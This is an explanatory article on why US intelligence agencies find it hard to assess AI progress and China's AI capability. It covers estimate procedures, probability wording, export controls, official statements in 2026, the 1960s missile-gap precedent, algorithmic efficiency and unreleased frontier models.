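# Why intelligence agencies struggle to track AI progress, and what that means for national security and export controls

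## What does an intelligence assessment of AI try to establish?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement, based on secret and public information, about something a government cannot simply look up, such as what another state can do or is likely to do next. American agencies have written them since the Second World War, mostly about armies, missiles and governments. Officials now also want to know how good China's best artificial intelligence systems are, how quickly they are improving and how far they trail American ones. The answers matter for military planning, cyber defence and decisions about which computer chips American companies may sell abroad.

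### Models and computing power

The systems at issue are mostly large general-purpose *models*. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text, images and other data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose that status within a year as better ones appear.

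Training and running a model takes computing power, or *compute*, which analysts measure in operations, chips or electricity. Each measure can be roughly converted into the others. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An analyst who knows the number of chips but not how heavily they were used, or for how long, can therefore be wrong about the total by a large factor.

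Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence agency, can download, run and test these *open-weight models*. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or keep the model to themselves. A developer can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost, so a laboratory that distils can have a better model than an analyst would expect from its chips.

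### Capability, pace and lead

The question "How good is Chinese AI?" covers three separate quantities. *Capability* is what a system can do now, *pace* is how fast that is improving, and *lead* is how many months one country is ahead of another. An assessment can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

Suppose an analyst scores models by the longest software task they can reliably finish, measured in the hours it would take a skilled human. She correctly measures 4 hours for the best Chinese open-weight model and 16 hours for the best commercially available American model. To convert this fourfold gap into months, she assumes that the American figure doubles every eight months, as it once did. The gap is two doublings, so she reports a lead of 16 months. But progress has sped up, and the figure now doubles every four months. American models were therefore at 4 hours only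 eight months ago, and her estimate of the lead is twice the true figure even though her measurements were correct.

If American capability doubles every T months, and A and C are the American and Chinese scores, the lead is T × log₂(A/C). If the analyst's tests understate both models by the same proportion, A/C does not change, so she gets the lead right but misjudges what both models can do. If the Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model that scores 8 hours, the true lead is four months, even though every published score is accurate.

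The most important quantity to assess depends on the decision being made. Someone defending a power grid next month needs to know what AI systems can do, while someone writing a trade rule that will take a year to have an effect needs to know the pace of progress and the size of any lead.

### Who answers the question, and from what

The American intelligence community has 18 members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), two are independent: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the rest. The other 16 sit inside six government departments, with nine in the Department of Defense. The National Security Agency handles signals and codes, the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produces intelligence from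 imagery and maps. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries. The Commerce Department, which decides on chip exports, has no member agency, so it reads intelligence on AI but doesn't produce it.

The US intelligence community's public guide, *How the IC Works*, sets out six steps from question to answer: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. For example, an official on the National Security Council might ask whether a particular Chinese laboratory could match the best American model within a year. Coordinators check what information the agencies already have and turn the gaps into requirements, such as finding out how many chips the laboratory has. Collectors gather the missing information, and other staff decode, translate and sort it. Analysts weigh it and write a judgement, often with alternative scenarios. The official who receives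 the judgement will usually have further questions, which start the next round.

The evidence comes mainly from four kinds of source:

- Human sources are people who pass on what they know, such as an engineer who has seen the laboratory's order book.
- Intercepted communications, or signals intelligence, are messages between people or between machines.
- Imagery, much of it from satellites, can show the size of a data centre and its power supply, though not which programs run inside.
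- Open-source intelligence is public or commercially available material: research papers, company accounts, job advertisements, and open-weight models themselves. The name has nothing to do with open-source software.

### Estimates and the annual threat assessment

The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior specialists within ODNI, produces it for the whole intelligence community. Senior policymakers, Congress or the council itself can start one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011). The council sets the questions, analysts draft the text, and agency representatives review it line by line. In 2011 the council had separate officers for East Asia, cyber issues, and science and technology, so an estimate on Chinese AI would have concerned at least three of them.

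National Intelligence Estimates have no fixed schedule. The intelligence community wrote about 1,500 between 1950 and 1973, or about 65 a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a guide from about 2008. Most of the recent ones remain secret. The guide gives three rough drafting times from before 2004: two to three weeks, four to eight weeks, and two months or more. Later estimates took longer, and the one on Iran's nuclear programme took 17 months.

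Opinions differ on how useful this coordination is. Agencies can record a dissent, which has sometimes been the most valuable part of the document. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators did not find the weapons that the majority had described. But the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* cites a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, who found that estimates rarely contained new analysis and mostly compiled judgements from earlier papers. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, complained that negotiation weakened the judgements.

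National Intelligence Estimates deal with foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service notes that they are not "net assessments", which would compare foreign capabilities directly with American ones. Determining who leads in AI requires such a comparison. The Service gives the Gulf War as an example of what can go wrong without one. According to intelligence assessments in late 1990, a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war took days, and a former committee staff member said afterwards that the senators had never received information about American forces, including the plan to use stealth aircraft. In AI, American capabilities are largely inside private companies, some of them in models the companies have not released.

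The Annual Threat Assessment, by contrast, covers every kind of threat in a few dozen unclassified pages. A law passed for the 2021 fiscal year requires it, and the director presents it at public hearings. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the coming year, and its section on AI, about a page long, names China as the most capable competitor. It came out on 18 March and used information available up to 14 March. The annual assessments give outsiders their most regular view of what the agencies think, but they are summaries, and most of the supporting evidence stays classified.

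The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which produced both products, lost staff and changed directors in 2026. On 28 July the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff cut (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Days earlier The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the Washington Post, had reported that about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council, by choice or otherwise, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on China, Russia and Europe. Jay Clayton took over as director in August and wants ODNI to return to coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report cited by Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*.

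### Probability and confidence

Since the Iraq failure the council has printed a box in every estimate to explain the difference between how likely something is and how sure the analysts are of their ground. The rules for the whole community are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analyst who expresses a probability in words must take the words from one of two fixed scales:

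| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The probability bands are wide enough that "likely" can describe a judgement with a 20% or a 45% chance of being wrong, and the reader cannot tell which the analyst meant.

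*Confidence* concerns the basis for the judgement: how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is and how well the analyst understands the subject. Agencies usually grade it low, moderate or high. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An invented judgement about a foreign model would therefore run like this:

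> The company's next model will likely match today's best American model. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one human source and on test scores the company published itself.

The first sentence puts the chance at 55 to 80%. The second means that this figure could change a lot with better evidence, not that the event is improbable, as a reader might easily assume. If the agency obtained a trial version and tested it thoroughly, it might still conclude that a match is likely, with the same 55 to 80% range, but with high confidence. Similarly, the chance of heads is 50% for a coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times and found fair, and 50% is also the sensible guess for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but only the guess about the bent coin should change much after ten tosses.

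The invented judgement also doesn't specify what "match" means, and neither scale can fix that. The word could refer to a mathematics exam, a week of programming or breaking into a computer network, and a model may match on one and fall well short on another. Under Directive 203, analysts should be precise about the nature and timing of what they expect as well as its likelihood, which for AI means naming the test.

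### Export controls

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules for most items with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip tells BIS what the item is, who will receive it and what for, and BIS grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, generally after consulting other departments. Chips are an obvious target for controls because, as ODNI observes, advanced ones let developers train the largest models at speeds and scales that might otherwise be out of reach. But BIS needs estimates of foreign capability to decide how powerful a chip must be before the rule applies. If Chinese firms can already make an equivalent chip in quantity, American companies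 lose sales under a ban that achieves little, but if those firms are years away, a permissive rule may give up much of the American lead.

Other controls apply to specific buyers. The BIS's *Entity List* page describes a register of foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. Sellers need a licence to send them specified items, even when other buyers in the same country could receive those items without one. The government's End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. BIS (2025) gives the legal test as reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This test requires a different kind of evidence from a chip threshold. The agencies may have low confidence in any estimate of China's overall position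 in AI and still have solid proof that a particular company supplies the Chinese military.

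## What have intelligence officials said about keeping up with AI?

Officials, members of Congress and outside experts have all said that American intelligence agencies are struggling to keep up with AI, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some mean that agencies are slow to adopt AI tools for their own work, others that agencies misjudge American models, and others that they misjudge foreign ones. An agency can have one of these problems without the others. For example, an agency with excellent software can still misjudge Chinese models.

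Who is speaking also matters. An agency director is usually more believable when he admits a weakness in his agency than when he praises it. Congressional overseers can read classified estimates but rarely publish what is in them. Officials who brief journalists anonymously may reveal things they could not say openly, but outsiders cannot check their claims. Independent critics can speak freely, but most have not seen the classified evidence.

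### Warnings in 2013 and 2024

Official concern about foreign technology predates today's AI models. In November 2013, a commission set up by Congress to review the intelligence agencies' research and development released the unclassified version of its *Report of the National Commission*. The commission warned that the faster pace of discovery worldwide would "heighten the risk of strategic or tactical surprise" and gradually reduce the agencies' advantages. *US Intelligence Challenged by Foreign Technological Innovation* (Aftergood, 2013) quoted this warning and summarised the commission's recommendations: more emphasis on scientific and technical intelligence, better coordination between competing programmes, and faster production of intelligence that officials could act on.

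The commission thought foreign countries could gain ground by improving their own work, by using "surreptitious methods", or because the United States lost skills or control of supply chains. All three are relevant to AI in China today. But the commission's warning was a general one about emerging technologies, made by overseers nine years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether analysts later got AI wrong.

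In March 2024, CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) reported that officials had warned that governments were "struggling to adapt" to the pace of technology. The wording in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* (2024) is narrower. It said that AI and biotechnology were spreading at a rate that made it hard for companies and governments to "shape norms regarding civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". This is a difficulty in making rules, which a government can face even if it measures the technology accurately.

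The same section of the 2024 assessment called Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. It said Chinese researchers were enthusiastic about using generative AI to discover drugs, but did not rank Chinese general-purpose models against American ones.

### The 2026 threat assessment

AI is far more prominent in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment than in the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In the March document, ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and writes that "robust progress" by other powers is challenging American economic competitiveness and security advantages. Its main judgement on China is that the country is "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and aims to replace the United States as global leader by 2030. ODNI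 adds that China is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad, using a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships.

This gives a ranking but no estimate of China's capability, its pace or the American lead. The AI section contains no estimate in months, no confidence level and none of the graded probability terms that Directive 203 prescribes. The 2030 date is China's target, which the agencies had also reported in 2025, and ODNI does not estimate how likely China is to meet it.

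Other parts of the assessment are much more specific. The agencies project that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they estimate that al-Qaeda probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. They acknowledge that the timeframe for quantum computing, the subject immediately after AI, is unclear, but they don't acknowledge similar uncertainty about AI.

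The agencies may have an estimate of China's lag in AI that they do not publish, or they may not have one. In the assessment's foreword, ODNI offers policymakers additional information in a classified setting. Outside critics have not shown that the agencies lack an estimate. The National Interest (2026) complained that the assessment "hedges on the most pressing threats", but its examples were current cyber operations, a crisis over Taiwan and the situation in Europe.

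### Three statements in June 2026

Officials took a more urgent tone on 22 June, when the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint statement. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. The agencies' leaders expected frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence in computer networks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

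In this official forecast, the leaders described the industry's expectations as too low. They did not say that their own agencies had misjudged anything. They gave company boards and executives conventional advice, which was to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can log in.

Two days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* linked the warning to foreign competition. Unnamed officials had told its reporters that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the alarm. Axios added that the two countries had got closer to the American frontier "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". This is the only one of these statements that directly describes a misjudgement of foreign AI, but Axios does not identify an agency or an estimate, or give figures for the gap analysts expected and the one they found.

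The public examples in the article show how foreign developers could have surprised the agencies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. Japan's Sakana AI built Fugu Ultra, an "orchestrator" that passes work between publicly available models, including American ones. Sakana said it could reach the level of Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips Japan had could still have failed to predict this, because much of the capability came from models that others had trained.

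Axios also quoted an outside critic, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who thought it quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". If he is right, the American lead is smaller than public tests suggest, but he gave no evidence that such private models exist.

The clearest official admission came on 30 June from CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. "I can't predict just how fast AI and other emerging technologies will advance," he said, and he called the pace of change astonishing even by the standards of the previous year. Being unable to predict the technology's overall progress doesn't imply that the CIA is unaware of what Chinese laboratories can do today, and Ratcliffe did not say how well the agency knows that.

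He said that before he took over, buying a new technology for use across the CIA took as long as 24 months on average, and a security assessment then added at least nine more. The whole process often took three years or more, by which time the product was out of date. At that rate, an AI system the agency chose in summer 2023 would have reached its officers in summer 2026.

### What Congress heard

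The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agencies, have been among the most insistent that AI is moving quickly. After an unclassified briefing by industry experts, the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the race with China was "moving much faster than many think". He did not say whether "many" included intelligence analysts. He drew several policy conclusions from the briefing, including the need for strict export controls, more computing power for the agencies and faster purchases of AI models. The experts had an interest in the outcome, since some of these measures would also benefit the AI industry.

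The committee returned to the subject at a hearing on 21 July. One witness, Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had advised the Biden White House on AI, recalled that the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination". The government had not taken seriously a threat that did not fit its existing categories, and had not connected information scattered across institutions. Buchanan saw a similar challenge in AI. "The technology is advancing faster than our institutions are adapting," he said. He added that the most important data points come from private companies.

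The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published on 31 August, quotes this testimony with approval. Buchanan spoke as a well-informed outsider, while the committee has access to classified work. The committee also found that private industry, rather than the intelligence community, is leading the development of AI. It found that the agencies underuse public and commercial information, even though reports based on such information make up 20% of the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary that agencies prepare for the president. The committee did not publish an example of a mistaken AI estimate.

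Much of what the committee wrote about AI concerns terrorists who might use it to build weapons, which it classes as a "Black Swan" risk. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) said that about 10% of the review deals with AI and complained that the review contained hardly any specific measures. That complaint is fair for the recommendation on terrorism, which asks officials to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from rogue actors, but less fair for the one on open-source intelligence, which calls for a separate line in each agency's budget, training standards and a formal job code.

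H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, raised a different concern at the July hearing: protecting American companies from theft. He said that efforts to counter foreign spies had "lagged way behind", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Theft can also affect estimates of AI progress, because an analyst who doesn't know about a theft will probably overestimate how long the thief will need to catch up.

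The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* also blamed Congress, arguing that the government was doing the opposite of what keeping up with AI would require. Its example was Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American communications companies. Congress let it expire in June. The practical effect may be smaller than that suggests, because the surveillance court has recertified the programme until mid-March 2027, according to the House committee.

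### How well does the evidence support each complaint?

The evidence that agencies adopt AI slowly is fairly strong. Ratcliffe gave figures for his own agency, and the House committee, which oversees it, has urged faster adoption. The 2013 commission had already included automated collection and analysis among its key concepts. Ratcliffe had some reason to make the old system look bad, because he was presenting himself as the person who had fixed it. He said the CIA had recently completed nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and was moving towards finishing most purchases within six months. The evidence is therefore good for the CIA before 2025 and weaker for the CIA now, and it does not cover the other 17 members of the intelligence community.

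There is much less evidence that agencies misjudge American models. Buchanan and the committee make a good case that the government depends on companies for its information, which makes errors plausible. But neither Ratcliffe nor the Five Eyes leaders described a case in which an agency assessed an American model incorrectly. National Intelligence Estimates leave out American technology, so an agency could fail to follow American models closely without ever writing down a mistaken judgement.

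The Axios report is the only direct support for the complaint about foreign models. Chinese progress plausibly surprised some analysts, given how well models such as GLM-5.2 performed in public tests. But those tests only measure what the models can do, and finding a forecasting error also requires knowing what the agencies expected. Suppose the best Chinese model was six months behind in mid-2026. Analysts who had predicted a 12-month gap a year earlier would have made a serious mistake, and those who had predicted seven months a trivial one, but "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated" would be accurate in both cases. By the agencies' own standards, one anonymous account without figures would justify only low confidence that they made a large error.

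### Reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem

Agencies can gain from exaggerating how hard it is to keep up with AI. A fast-moving threat is a good argument for a larger budget, and an agency that has warned loudly is less likely to be blamed for a surprise. When they spoke in June, the Five Eyes leaders also wanted executives to improve their companies' security, and Ratcliffe wanted to persuade technology suppliers that the CIA had become easier to work with. Anonymous officials may have policy aims too, such as tighter controls on chips, but readers cannot judge those aims without knowing who the officials are.

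Officials also have reasons to say too little. If an agency explains which Chinese projects it cannot see, Beijing learns what it has managed to hide. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and a pessimistic estimate may be politically unwelcome. President Trump had told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot", so an official who reported a rapidly shrinking lead would have contradicted him.

The House committee's review contains an earlier example of analysts holding back. After the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole in 2000, CIA analysts stopped distributing written reports about who was responsible because they presumed the government did not want papers that might leak and limit the president's options.

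Comparing old estimates with later events would avoid some of these problems, because it would rely less on what officials choose to say about themselves. The committee found that agencies examine their failures but make less effort to compare them with the cases they got right. It wants them to ask whether they had evidence that could have disproved a judgement, and whether they would have read the same reports differently if the reports had been about another country. For AI, a reviewer could check dated estimates of the American lead against the models that Chinese laboratories turned out to have. The reviewer would need to include estimates that overestimated China, since agencies that err equally in both directions need a different remedy from agencies that always underestimate it.

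## Why is AI progress hard for intelligence agencies to track?

Declassified documents show that American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, then corrected most of the error within a few months. They could do so because cameras could find missile launchers and analysts could count them. AI has no good equivalent to launchers, which leads to several other difficulties.

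### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviets could probably have 100 ICBMs ready about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 after two or at most three years. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* summarised a 1958 estimate that allowed for 500 in 1962, or possibly 1961.

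Those figures described what the Soviet Union could build, but in February 1960 the agencies estimated that it probably would build 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Six months later they disagreed about how many launchers it would have by mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected about 200, the director of central intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700. The agencies acknowledged in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the known test range. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy and production habits and their "sense of the tempo" of the programme. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

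In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. Officials called that figure "probably too high" in a memorandum of 6 September, since published by the State Department, and later that month the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. Their projection from February 1960 had been too high by a factor of between 6 and 20. The new estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributed the small number to an apparent decision by Soviet leaders in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first rockets and wait for a better design.

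Censors have removed most of the passages about sources from the 1961 text, but the CIA (1975) credits agents, intercepted communications and photographs with closing "an information gap of major proportions". The photographs included the first ones from spy satellites. Launch complexes were easy to photograph because they were large, stayed in one place and took more than 18 months to build. They also looked much like the installations at the test range, so analysts knew what to search for. By September, analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the places they had suspected were empty. This allowed them to set a lower limit of 10, which assumed a token force at the test range and one other complex, and an upper limit of 25, which allowed for a few complexes they might have missed.

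The Air Force still disagreed and put the force at about 50. But the agencies' estimates had ranged from "a few" to 125 earlier that month, so the photographs had eliminated most of that range.

### What could an analyst count in AI?

The closest thing to a launcher is a data centre, which is also large, fixed and slow to build. But a launcher was part of the weapon, whereas a data centre full of chips is only an input to a model. Two laboratories with identical data centres can produce very different models, so to estimate capability an analyst also has to know how each laboratory uses its chips, and with what data and algorithms.

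Counting models doesn't work either. A model is a file that a developer can copy in minutes or keep on a few disks in an ordinary office. The number of models also doesn't matter much, because one very good model is worth more than fifty mediocre ones.

Even the companies that build frontier models disagree about what to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that this number leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost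 the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. An intelligence agency that obtained every company's loss figures could therefore still rank the models in the wrong order.

### Better algorithms make a chip count go out of date

Even if an agency knows exactly how many chips a Chinese laboratory has, and that number never changes, the agency will lose track of the laboratory's progress because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *Effective compute*, or compute adjusted for these improvements, can rise quickly while the number of chips stays the same.

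The best-known recent measurement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute that went into training it, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

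If training efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, a chip count that is t years old understates what those chips can now train by a factor of g^t. With g = 6, the factor is about 2.4 after six months and 6 after a year. For example, if ten thousand chips perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a year later they can use the same number of operations to train a model as good as one that would have needed 2.1 × 10^26 at the start.

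An agency that knew g could correct for it. But Ho and colleagues estimated g at about 4 from Meta's LLaMA 2 models and about 20 from its LLaMA 3.1 models, though they distrust the second figure. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Age of the chip count | Understated by, if g = 4 | If g = 6 | If g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
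| 12 months | 4 times | 6 times | 20 times |

Their full range is wider still, from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50.

The calculation also applies a frontier average to every laboratory. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A laboratory with few chips may therefore gain less than sixfold. A Chinese laboratory also has to discover each improvement, read about it or steal it, but followers can copy what leaders have already worked out. One online essay, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, puts the rate for followers as high as 60-fold, though the discussion beneath it gives several reasons to think this is too high. The follower rate is the relevant one for China, and it is even less certain than the frontier rate.

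### Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude

Analysts can also misjudge how much compute was used to train a model. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. He attributed this to improvements in algorithms, which he thinks account for most of the growth in capability in recent years.

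One example shows how large the error in outside estimates could be. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, on the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, he halved the chip figure to about 25,000. He also pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more than 10^26 operations.

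Nesov was studying an American company with public prices and publicly available products, and he was still off by a factor of about two. An intelligence agency has secret sources that he lacks, but it studies companies in a country that works hard to keep foreign spies out.

Overestimating the compute needed to train a frontier model can lead analysts to underestimate China. An analyst who thinks training takes 3 × 10^26 operations may dismiss a Chinese laboratory that can manage only 10^26, which is a possible rival if 10^26 is enough. Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. And a Chinese laboratory could match Anthropic's low figure only with equally good algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently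 than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Anthropic has a policy interest here because it wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for AI rules from 10^26 operations to 10^25. But that change would regulate more of its own models, so it had little obvious reason to make the figures look small.

### Unreleased models

An AI laboratory can train, test and use a model without anyone outside knowing it exists, whereas the Soviet Union had to build its missile launchers in the open before it could use them.

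Anthropic's December disclosure gives a rare measurement of how far private models can be ahead of public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces the scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4 on the company's capability index. Three internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Anthropic's internal models therefore passed Fable 5.2 between August and September, so by November its best public model was two to three months behind its best private one. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model.

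Delays like these can distort estimates of the American lead in either direction. Let P be the lead as it appears from public releases, and let d(US) and d(China) be the months each side's best laboratory waits between reaching a level of capability and releasing a model at that level. Then

true lead = P + d(US) − d(China)

The true American lead depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model. With a public lead of seven months and an American delay of three, the true lead is seven months if the Chinese also wait three, nine if they wait one, and four if they wait six. Anthropic has now published enough for outsiders to estimate its delay. To estimate a Chinese laboratory's delay, an agency would need a similar disclosure or a secret source, such as an employee who has used the unreleased model.

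Chinese companies may release models soon after building them, because a company trying to win customers from better-known American rivals loses business by holding back its best work. But the government might want a model kept private if it was useful for espionage or war, in which case the delay would be longest for the models that concern American agencies most.

### What only the companies know

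During the missile gap, the American government was funding its own ICBMs, so it had a good idea of what they required and how long they took to build, and could use that knowledge to judge Soviet progress. In AI, private companies have the equivalent knowledge, and they generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that publishing Anthropic's figures would have a downside for the company too, but that the subject had become too important to keep secret.

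Agencies also lack some information about the pace of progress. If AI systems do more of the research that produces new AI systems, progress may speed up before any better model reaches the public. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this automation of research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They think the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be "far less reliable". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides initial figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its compute.

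Even invited outsiders can find it hard to pass on what they learn. The evaluation organisation METR spent months investigating AI-driven acceleration inside Anthropic and published a redacted report in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" it. This disagreement concerned an American company that had let investigators in, and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to give the CIA similar access.

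### Yearly reports on a technology that changes monthly

The cut-off date for the latest Annual Threat Assessment was 14 March 2026. Between then and December, Anthropic alone announced or released Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If the next edition also appears in March, the current one's evidence will be a year old by the time it is replaced, and any link it made between chips and capability could be wrong by a factor of about 6.

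Long drafting times have the same effect. The estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took 17 months. If an estimate on AI took as long and used a chip count from the first month, then at a sixfold yearly gain it would understate what the chips could train by a factor of almost 13 on the day it came out. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Davidson thinks the companies themselves probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

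The agencies can also report outside this calendar. They write daily briefs and short memoranda, and in September 1961 they replaced their June estimate of Soviet missiles after getting better evidence. Problems arise when officials keep relying on a formal judgement after the analysts have privately changed their minds, or when nobody has asked for an update.

More frequent reports would also bring more false alarms. Ho and colleagues ran simulations in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations of steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An agency that issued a warning after every such signal would soon lose its readers' trust, so it has to delay some warnings while it checks them.

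### Too few specialists with clearances

To judge a foreign model, an agency needs people who understand how developers train models and who have a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material. In Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that agencies had to make it much easier to recruit people with the technical knowledge to understand what other countries can do.

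Security clearances make it harder for agencies to recruit AI experts. The government investigates an applicant's background before she can start secret work, while an AI company can hire her immediately and usually pay her more. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance. Even when an expert is cleared, her knowledge may be out of date by the time she starts. If an engineer leaves a frontier laboratory and waits a year to see her first secret report, she will be judging Chinese models by methods that her former colleagues may have dropped.

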